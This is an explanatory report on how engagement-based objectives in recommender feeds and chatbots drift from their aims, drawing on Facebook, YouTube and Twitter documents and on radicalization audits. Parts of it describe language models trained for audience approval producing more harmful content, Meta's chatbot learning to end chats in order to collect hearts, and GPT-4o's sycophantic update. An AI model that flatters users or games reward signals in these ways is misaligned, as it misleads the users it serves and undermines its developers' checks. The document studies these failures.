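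El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Training for popularity doesn't always produce more falsehood, however. With one training method, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for one model, Qwen, but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent for the other, Llama. These models write posts rather than rank them, so they are more like the two newspaper editors than the feed. El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

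Meta has tried this kind of training on its live chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of the chatbot trained partly on a prediction of whether users would react with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In an A/B test, the version that gave this prediction the most weight received 28 percent more hearts than the baseline. It was more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and said "bye" in 2.8 percent of its messages, up from 0.72 percent. The model had learned to end conversations because users tended to leave a heart at the end of one.

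Meta's researchers wanted satisfied users and nobody asked the chatbot for more goodbyes, so this is a means gap in a deployed system. The chatbot exploited a habit that users already had, and the test measured their reactions without checking whether their tastes or moods were different afterwards. The result is therefore not evidence that the chatbot changed anyone.

Han and colleagues also suggest using the forecast, together with checks on helpfulness and safety, to decide which new models to release. That would be an outer selection loop much like the one in the simple tests. But they calculate the forecast on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, so a model can't improve its score by changing the people who write them. A model could improve its score that way in a live test that keeps users with one version for weeks.

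### Evidence from real feeds

In every recommender simulation described here, the researchers decided beforehand how users would respond. Krueger and colleagues made users' interest grow with exposure, and Kasirzadeh and Evans made partisans' views harden when they saw the other side. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they warn that not every real setting will be like that. If the simulated users had had fixed tastes, the systems could not have learned to change them. The experiments can therefore show that a training method will exploit a weakness if users have it, but they can't show that real people do.

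The assumptions have some support, because studies of real people have found that repetition makes claims more believable and that opposing views can harden partisans' positions. But in the simulation with 30 political posts, the extra clicks in the second half had to make up for those lost in the second quarter. The simulation can't show whether a real person's tastes would change enough, or for long enough, for that to happen.

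How platforms train their systems also matters. Carroll and colleagues cite reinforcement learning work by YouTube, Meta and others that produced significant practical gains, although De Pasquale and colleagues still call the approach largely experimental. A ranker like X's may have an incentive to change its users that its training hides, unless A/B tests reveal it.

Direct evidence is hard to get. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Barlacchi and colleagues still list limited access to companies' data and short periods of observation among the obstacles to studying real feedback loops.

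To look for changes in users, an operator could run the same A/B test in two ways, once keeping each user on one version and once reassigning users every day. In the invented example, version B wins the two-week test by 0.125 clicks a day when users stay on one version and loses by 0.2 when they are reassigned daily. This reversal would suggest that B won because its users had changed in some way. If the operator then gave everyone the same feed for a month and the groups that had stayed on A and B still clicked on different things, the change would have outlasted the feed that caused it. The operator would still have to ask users whether their tastes had changed or only their knowledge, and whether they welcomed the change.

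Showing that a recommender changes its users' tastes would not show that it had learned to seek that change. To test for that, the operator could train two copies of a long-horizon recommender on the same data but give one copy no credit for anything users do after their next click. If the copies then recommended different posts to the same users, credit for later clicks would explain the difference. The operator would still have to find out whether those clicks came from altered tastes or from something else, such as users not yet being bored.

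Old A/B tests could show whether selection by operators has the same result. This would require checking several hundred of them to see whether versions that changed their users won more often than versions that didn't. Only the companies have those records, including those of the versions that lost.

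## How platforms' measures came apart from their aims

Companies keep most of their A/B tests private, but outsiders know much about why they chose certain measures and what happened afterwards. YouTube explained its ranking changes in blog posts, and Twitter published a study of its own feed. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave Congress a large collection of internal documents in 2021. Neither kind of source is complete, because a company writes its blog posts to look good and a whistleblower is likely to copy whatever alarms her. But they help establish when staff adopted a measure and when they learned its effects, which separates the effects nobody chose from those staff knew about and kept.

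### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube's suggestions favored videos that attracted clicks. YouTube explained in a blog post that year that this rewarded uploaders for enticing thumbnails, even if viewers stopped watching soon after clicking. In March 2012, the company therefore changed its suggestions to favor videos that increased the time people spent watching, and in October it announced the same change for search.

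YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that viewers were happier, and it also had commercial reasons to want it. People were watching more than 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household still spent several hours a day watching television, and YouTube wanted to become "the most important media in more people's lives".

Watch time was a better proxy in one respect, because a viewer who abandons a video after ten seconds no longer counts as a success. But it was still flawed, since the man with the illness posts would add to watch time even while he was frightened.

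The new measure also covered a longer period than clicks had. YouTube wanted to increase viewing time on the next video and the ones after it, and described its target as a longer viewing session. A system with that target scores better by recommending a video that makes someone want to watch three more, even if another video would have suited them better at the time. But a session is much shorter than the months over which Russell imagines a feed remaking its users.

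Within a few years YouTube stopped relying on watch time alone. According to Fortune (2019), a spokeswoman said the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged partly from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it was also introducing a measure called "quality watch time".

In January 2019, YouTube said it would begin recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false accounts of the September 11 attacks. By December it had made more than 30 changes. YouTube (2019) reported that the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen 70 percent between the start of the effort in January and a four-week period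 in September and October.

The 70 percent drop is large, but it covers only one way viewers reached the videos. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that such recommendations had accounted for 50 of every 100 hours Americans spent on borderline videos. The same cut would leave 15 of those 50 hours, so the total would fall from 100 to 65, provided viewers didn't find the videos some other way. YouTube also decided which videos counted as borderline and did the measuring. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* put borderline videos' share of US viewing at a fraction of 1 percent, less than that of meditation videos.

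YouTube openly chose watch time as its measure, and nothing in its posts suggests that anyone there wanted to promote flat-earth videos. Recommending them was unintended at first. It is harder to say whether YouTube later chose to keep recommending them, because we can't tell from the posts when staff first noticed the problem. The company acted fairly quickly if they noticed in 2018, but tolerated the problem for years if they noticed in 2014. The 2019 changes were also exceptions to the ranking. YouTube held back a kind of video it had decided not to recommend, which does nothing about harmful videos that nobody has yet thought to classify.

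### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 ranking change is much better documented. In January of that year, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favor posts that prompted friends and family to interact. He cited research suggesting that such interaction was better for people's well-being than passively watching videos, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

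Internal documents show a second motive, a fear among staff that users might eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. The two motives are compatible. An employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

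A data scientist later wrote that Facebook's teams "never really figured out" why activity had declined. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe one employee's theory in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee argued that because ranking hides the posts of people you have little in common with, accepting them as friends has no drawback. People then collect hundreds of loose acquaintances and become less willing to post anything personal. Other employees disagreed, but if the theory was right, ranking had helped cause the decline that Facebook was now trying to reverse with a different ranking.

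Facebook's written objective was a points total called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, one with at least about five words, earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. It ordered the feed to encourage as many points as possible.

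Staff settled on the first version of these numbers in little more than a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article by Metz, describes how they did it. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback were meaningful to them, and learned that who responded mattered more than how. They also ran experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback.

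The scale partly measured what gets people to post again, which is different from what they find meaningful. A comment could earn a high weight because it brings its recipient back to the app, and an insult may do that as effectively as a kind word. Many people in the survey placed a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with no added text counted as much as five likes.

The discount for strangers was also too small to make the total mainly reflect interactions between friends. A long comment from a stranger was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, the same as nine likes from friends if friends' likes counted in full. In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about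 race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. If all 16,000 had been long comments between strangers, they would have been worth 144,000 points.

### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked by the company's usual measures. Comments fell more slowly, and in most places more people used Facebook each day. According to one memo, content shared by close friends was more trustworthy and users found it more meaningful. But in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had become worse.

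In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a researcher reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers. An outrageous headline could attract both the comments and the clicks, so the finding doesn't show that one caused the other. Either way, publishers had a reason to write such headlines, and the researcher warned that some would do so "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

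Political parties noticed the incentive too. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative, which the team attributed to the ranking change. Spanish parties told the researchers they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works".

These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has a reason to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed also had a grievance, because its traffic fell 13 percent in the first half of 2018. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who blames the ranking for polarization in general, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint, shared by Facebook's own data scientists, that the ranking rewarded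 divisive posts.

### The angry emoji

Facebook sometimes acted slowly on such findings, as its treatment of one button shows. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, gives the weights Facebook assigned to emoji reactions over time, measured in likes.

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
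| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook originally gave emoji reactions more weight than likes because it reasoned that someone who picks an emoji has been moved more than someone who taps "like". It also tended to set high weights for features it wanted people to adopt, which reflected its marketing plans more than a judgment about what users value. At one point, a live video could count for up to 600 times as much as other posts.

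A Facebook staff member asked early on whether favoring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press the angry button to show dislike, but pressing it led Facebook to show them more of the same.

In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Staff twice proposed cutting the reaction's weight that year, but it stayed the same both times. When they proposed cutting it to zero in July 2020, they asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

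After Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. But Facebook changed other weights at about the same time, so this cut may not explain all of the improvement.

The "angry" button also mattered less overall than its fame suggests. According to a 2020 document, people pressed "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2 percent of the points from those three buttons. They could still raise the ranking of posts that drew many of them, but comments, worth up to 30 points, probably did more to reward quarrels.

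### Fixes and their price

Facebook's integrity staff, who worked on content quality, often tried to limit harmful posts without changing the objective. One method was to halve a suspect post's score. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion, which was enough to reach the top of any feed even after being halved.

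Facebook's ranking gave extra credit to posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains, and researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In the spring of 2020, Facebook removed this credit for political and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She told colleagues that he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

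By then MSI had become a goal in its own right. Facebook had introduced it as a proxy for people's well-being, but its chief executive now cited it as a reason to reject a change meant to protect them. Yet staff had been willing to weaken MSI when it hurt growth. In April 2018 they found that it was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones, and within about five months, by the end of September, they had shifted the balance back toward video in 11 countries. After the memo on outrage, Facebook took well over a year to remove the reshare credit for political and health posts. In April 2019 it did introduce a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions, but it is unclear from the documents where the company used it.

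Facebook did not set out to reward outrage, but it later kept the rewards in place. The staff who designed MSI seem to have wanted friendly conversation and more activity, and to have expected the two to go together. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes Haugen as saying that nobody at Facebook was malevolent but the incentives were "misaligned". That is fair to the designers in 2017, but it is a weaker defense of the executives who had read the memos by 2020. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. In a case about a different harm, a Los Angeles jury found in 2026 that Meta and YouTube had each known their platforms could be dangerous for minors, as the Associated Press reported in *States take Meta to trial in California* (2026).

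### Extremist groups

Facebook had an earlier warning about another recommender, which suggests groups to join. A 2016 internal review found that 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups came through the company's tools, mostly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook Blocks Measures Aimed At Curbing Presence Of Extremist Groups* (2020) summarizes the Wall Street Journal's report on the review.

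People often read too much into the 64 percent figure. Some of these people would presumably have found the groups anyway, although a summary on a website of the Social Science Research Council says they joined only because the algorithm recommended them. The figure also needs to be compared with the share for other kinds of groups. If suggestions had accounted for 64 percent of joins to gardening groups too, the tools would have been promoting extremism no more strongly than gardening. Facebook would still have had a reason to stop recommending extremist groups, because recommending them to strangers, unlike recommending gardening groups, can do harm.

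A slide in another internal presentation read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." Executives weakened or blocked the proposed remedies, reportedly because the changes might affect conservatives disproportionately and reduce engagement. Facebook later said it would stop recommending political groups. After 2016 the company knew that its suggestions were helping to recruit extremists, and it kept them running for years, though nobody appears to have intended that effect.

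### A pattern Twitter could not explain

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021), a study published by Twitter, examined whether the platform's ranked feed favored some politicians over others. It compared users who had the ranked feed with a control group who saw the newest posts first. For example, if a senator's posts reach 2 percent of the control group and 3 percent of users with the ranked feed, ranking has amplified them by 50 percent. The study covered millions of users, posts by elected officials in seven countries between April and August 2020, and 6.2 million news articles shared in the United States.

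Twitter amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in every country studied except Germany, according to The Daily Dot, and right-leaning news outlets more than left-leaning ones. The company admitted that it was much harder to say why. Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties might use different strategies on Twitter, but they had not tested this. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, said the company could not model what happens when people interact with an algorithm in the real world, according to Gizmodo.

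Twitter argued that amplification is a problem only if it comes from the algorithm's design rather than from how people interact with it. The ranking formula makes these two causes hard to separate. If right-wing posts draw more replies, the boost they get from the ranking depends on both those replies and the high weight Twitter gave to replies. An A/B test could have shown whether lowering that weight shrank the political difference.

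Of all these effects, this one is the least likely to have been chosen. Twitter's own researchers looked for it and published it, but could not trace it to a decision. Leaving the feed unchanged after October 2021 was a decision, but staff could hardly know what to change before they knew the cause. They also couldn't tell whether the pattern was a fault or reflected what people wanted to read.

### What users say they want

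Researchers can find out whether a feed serves its users or only holds their attention by asking those users. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed before the person could see them, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, their own reactions and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

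The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings normally vary.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations means the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68 percent of the chronological ones. The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they made readers think less of their political opponents.

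The last row comes closest to measuring the proxy gap directly. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Users slightly preferred that feed's tweets overall to the ones they would have seen without ranking, but for political tweets they preferred the unranked selection. Engagement therefore conflicted with users' stated wishes mainly on politics, and a feed that mostly shows someone recipes may be serving them well.

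Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what the person had said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other side. It contained about as much hostility toward the reader's opponents as before. A platform that gave people what they ask for might therefore show them fewer arguments between the two sides and more agreement that the other side is awful. The experiment couldn't show what would happen if the platform could search for polite disagreement, because it had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and half of those had already been selected for engagement.

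The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and people may say in a survey that they want better things than they really do. A later study by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoids some of this by asking about values in general before looking at the feed. They recruited 715 American users in the fall of 2024 and compared how each person ranked 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with the values expressed in the posts that X moved up. A score of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, −1 means they are in reverse order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

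Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. Posts that the ranking favored scored −0.15, so X slightly promoted what people valued less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may be the reason. People liked and reposted things that fit their values, but they also, especially Democrats, replied to things that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the reactions recorded, but in the weights X published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If every other reaction had counted as one like, replies would have supplied about two thirds of the total weight. A Democrat who replied to Republican posts to argue with them would then, in effect, be prompting X to show more Republican posts.

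This might also explain some of what puzzled Twitter in 2021. But the evidence on replies is thin, since it comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, and nobody has tested the explanation by changing the weight on replies. If the explanation is right, there was a means gap on top of a proxy gap, because the company chose to reward replies and the ranking then favored posts that drew them by provoking disagreement.

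### How creators widen the gap

All of these comparisons treat the supply of posts as fixed, but the people who write posts respond to the ranking. By 2012, some YouTube creators had shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more watch time. YouTube told both groups that this wouldn't work and that they should make videos people wanted to watch. On Facebook, people discovered that a comment containing only a full stop counted the same as 15 likes, and used such comments to push posts up the feed.

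This kind of adaptation makes the measure less reliable, as Goodhart's law predicts. Peretti told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

It also makes the effect of a ranking hard to measure. In an invented example, 10 percent of available posts are angry, and the ranking makes an angry post twice as likely to appear as a calm one. Publishers notice, and the angry share of their posts rises to 30 percent. The table shows the percentage of posts users see that are angry.

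| | Newest posts first | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Before publishers adapt | 10% | 18% |
| After publishers adapt | 30% | 46% |

Once publishers have adapted, users see 36 percentage points more anger than they would if nobody had ever ranked posts this way. A researcher who compares the two feeds at that point will attribute only 16 points to ranking, because the chronological feed has become angrier too. Milli and colleagues mention this as a reason their own figures may be too low. An operator who drops the ranking overnight will at first bring anger down only to 30 percent, and it won't fall further until publishers change their habits.

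When people adapt their posts to a platform's ranking, it becomes harder to separate the effects the operator chose from those it didn't. Nobody at Facebook told a Polish party to write more attacks, but the ranking gave the party an incentive to do so, and its staff knowingly responded. Facebook and the party could each blame the other for the resulting anger.

### A reminder to go to sleep

Sometimes an operator's attempt to reduce engagement increases it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In the spring of 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For a random tenth of users, it slightly raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and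 5 a.m. for about a week. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. In the group with the boost, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher and total use was 2.18 percent higher. In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

The boost raised the share of the group who received a reminder, a single video of less than thirty seconds, from about 2 percent to 18 percent. That 16-point difference in exposure has to account for the whole effect, so late-night use rose by an estimated 93 percent among the people who received a reminder because of the boost.

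Luo and colleagues prefer the explanation that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity entertainment to detect that they liked it. On this account, the reminders accidentally tested whether they did, the users watched, and the system changed what it showed them afterwards. In support, Luo and colleagues found that the mix of videos shifted toward categories popular with fans of celebrities and stayed that way after the campaign ended.

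Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign almost certainly raised usage. Why it did so is less certain. During the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of the feed grew by only about 1.5 percent relative to its earlier level, while the share for games grew by nearly 4 percent. The new mix could also be partly a result of the extra viewing rather than its cause, since people who stay up later may watch different things at 3 a.m. than at noon.

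If Luo and colleagues are right, this is an unusually clear means gap. The platform said publicly that it wanted people to sleep, and staff designed the campaign for that purpose. But they left the system's objective unchanged, so it used the reminders, like any other video, to learn what keeps people watching. The platform plainly did not choose this effect during the campaign. Whether it later chose to keep the effect depends on what staff did once they saw the results. The company had a financial reason to keep it, since it earns its money from the time people spend on the app.

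### The same failure in a chatbot

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several signals to score each answer. The company wanted answers that were correct, helpful and safe as well as popular. In the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

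The arithmetic is the same as in a feed. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9 (OpenAI hasn't published the real figures). If the ratings make up a fifth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The order flips once the ratings make up more than a third. This can happen even if nobody wants flattery and each signal is reasonable by itself.

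Like the training, the checks before release did not properly account for sycophancy. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured it. Users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, as one would expect if it had learned to please them. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but after weighing their doubts against the test results, OpenAI released it.

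OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI did not choose the sycophancy and did not keep it after learning of it, although the testers had given the company a reason to look harder.

Facebook's staff took more than a year to get from a clear warning to a partial fix, but their task was harder in some ways. OpenAI could go back to an earlier version, and ordinary users could see the fault in a single conversation, whereas people can detect an angrier feed only by comparing thousands of feeds. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release based on testers' judgment even when the A/B tests look good, which is close to the opposite of what Zuckerberg told Stepanov in 2020.

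## What audits of filter bubbles and radicalization found

People outside a company can't run its A/B tests, but they can audit its recommender system by recording what it recommends and to whom. Most of the audits described here examine YouTube, because a suspicion spread after the 2016 US election that its recommendations radicalize viewers. The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022) traces this suspicion to Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer. Chaslot reported that more than 80 percent of the videos YouTube recommended on the eve of the vote favored Donald Trump, whether the search began with "Trump" or "Clinton". In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

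That charge contains three claims, and each could be true without the others. Suppose a woman watches a video complaining about her city's taxes. The first claim is that YouTube then creates a filter bubble, narrowing what she sees toward what she already likes or believes, so she gets more tax complaints and less of everything else. The second is that YouTube leads her step by step to videos calling for the overthrow of the government. Most people would call this progression a rabbit hole. The third is that the videos change what she believes. A feed full of sourdough videos is narrow without being extreme, and someone who reaches an extremist video may be disgusted by it rather than persuaded.

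Audits can test the first two claims because both are about what appears on the screen. To test the third, researchers have to measure opinions, as they did in the experiments reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Auditors have used four main methods.

| Method | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl without a history | Follow recommendations from an account that has watched nothing | Real users get personalized recommendations |
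| Sock puppet | Have an automated account watch chosen videos, then record what YouTube offers it | The researchers invented its habits |
| Browsing panel | Record what volunteers watch, and sometimes what YouTube offers them | The user's choices and the system's influence are mixed together |
| Counterfactual bot | Copy a real person's history into several automated accounts, then have some of them follow recommendations by a fixed rule | A bot has no tastes that could change |

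### Crawls without a viewing history

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, sorted 349 channels into four groups. They treated the alt-right, a loose white supremacist movement, as the most extreme. The "alt-lite" flirts with the same ideas but denies being white supremacist. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily holding extreme views. The fourth group was large media channels, included for comparison.

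Viewing records are private, so Ribeiro and colleagues used 72 million public comments to track people's movement from one group of channels to another. About 40 percent of those who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the two milder groups. The share who had come from the media channels never exceeded 6 percent.

The 40 percent figure is the share of alt-right commenters who came from milder channels, not the chance that a viewer of those channels will become an alt-right commenter. For example, suppose 100,000 people comment on milder channels, and 1,000 of them later become alt-right commenters, out of 2,500 in total. Then 40 percent of alt-right commenters came from milder channels, but only 1 percent of the milder channels' commenters moved. The comments also don't show why people moved. Hosts from different groups often appeared on each other's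 shows, so a viewer could have discovered a white supremacist through a guest appearance.

Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than 2 million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated users who followed them at random for five clicks. At the time, YouTube suggested related channels as well as videos. About one in 25 simulated users who started at an alt-lite channel and followed channel suggestions reached an alt-right channel, compared with about one in 2,000 who followed video recommendations. Even that lower rate is probably too high, because the simulation ignored links to channels outside the study, which made up more than three quarters of all links.

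A few months later, in *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) said they had refuted the popular claims about radicalization. They labeled 816 political channels and estimated how often YouTube recommended each one to viewers of the others. The net flow of recommendations ran from small independent channels, on both the left and the right, toward mainstream and partisan media such as CNN and Fox News. White supremacist and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations. They concluded that YouTube "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content.

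Ledwich and Zaitsev collected the recommendations with an anonymous account that had watched nothing. McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, rewrote their abstract to say that the finding covers new YouTube users with no viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev thought it unlikely that YouTube would use vastly different criteria for people with accounts, but said they had seen recommendations become more finely tuned with use. A woman who has spent a year watching videos complaining about taxes may get quite different suggestions from a newcomer.

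The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions. In both, YouTube's video recommendations seldom led a newcomer to white supremacists. The studies disagree mainly about whether commenters represent the audience. Ledwich and Zaitsev considered them unrepresentative because few viewers comment and some who do only want to argue. A popular video by the psychologist Jordan Peterson, for example, had 4.7 million views but only ten thousand comments. Ribeiro and colleagues had checked 900 comments and found only five that criticized the video they were posted on. This answers the objection about arguing, but not the objection that few viewers comment.

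*Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) found that six of seven studies of extremist content implicated YouTube's recommendations in creating pathways to it. However, a pathway may be only a possible route. One of the six studies showed that users could get from a video made to counter extremism to an extremist one in two clicks, but left open how many people do.

In *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes*, Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues (2026) examined 154,311 YouTube recommendation links on 40 topics. The networks around conspiracy topics were small and sparse, which suggests that few recommendations lead to conspiracy videos. YouTube recommended videos with more views more often, but a video's positive or negative tone made no difference. This is mild evidence against the idea that YouTube directly favors negative videos, although a negative tone could still help a video indirectly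 by attracting views.

### Sock puppets with political tastes

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) built a watch history for each of 100,000 sock puppet accounts. Each account watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds apiece, from one of five political groups ranging from very left to very right. It then opened YouTube's homepage and, starting from another video, followed the "up next" recommendation for 20 steps.

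To place a video on the political scale, they looked at the Twitter users who had shared it and counted the well-known partisans whom those users followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

R is the number of follows of people on the right, and L is the number on the left. If a video's sharers have 30 follows on the right and 10 on the left, its slant is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or +0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1, and a video at +0.6 or above counts as very right.

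The homepage recommendations were clear evidence of a filter bubble. The first video was very left for 58 percent of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5 percent of the very-right ones. But the homepage was more varied than the puppets' viewing history, since they had watched only very partisan videos. About 16 percent of the very-left puppets got a right-wing video in first place.

Videos showed little sign of becoming more extreme along the trail. Among the very-right videos that YouTube recommended to very-right puppets, the average slant rose from +0.77 to +0.79 over 20 steps. On the left, it went from −0.75 to −0.79. With so many puppets, even a tiny shift is statistically significant, and Haroon and colleagues considered these shifts too small to matter much.

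Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations to channels that earlier researchers had listed as "problematic". These rose from 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, yet 36.1 percent of the puppets were recommended at least one such channel. Small chances at each step can add up to a large one over many steps. At 2 percent a step, about a third of users would be recommended such a channel within 20 steps.

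The lists include socialists and religious conservatives as well as white supremacists and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, so this result does not mean that a third of users meet extremists. Ledwich and Zaitsev, who drew up one of the lists, had put the commentator Ben Shapiro among the religious conservatives. The puppets also clicked whatever came up next, which no real person does for long.

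An earlier experiment with personalized accounts, *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, gives the homepage result some support. It covered YouTube, Reddit and Gab, a small social network popular with the far right. Of the three, only YouTube promoted extreme material to accounts with a far-right history.

### Who watches extremist channels

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) examined how real people reach such videos. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record what they watched and what YouTube recommended beside it. The study used experts' lists of "extremist" channels, such as that of the former Klan leader David Duke, and of "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The alternative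 list is broad, and Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for more than a fifth of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

Only 6 percent of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15 percent watched one from an alternative channel. Just 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. Most of the views came from subscribers. About half of the views came directly after a page outside YouTube, such as another social network, but so did 42 percent of views of mainstream news videos.

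Chen and colleagues then defined a rabbit hole by a set of conditions and counted the cases that matched as they added each one.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
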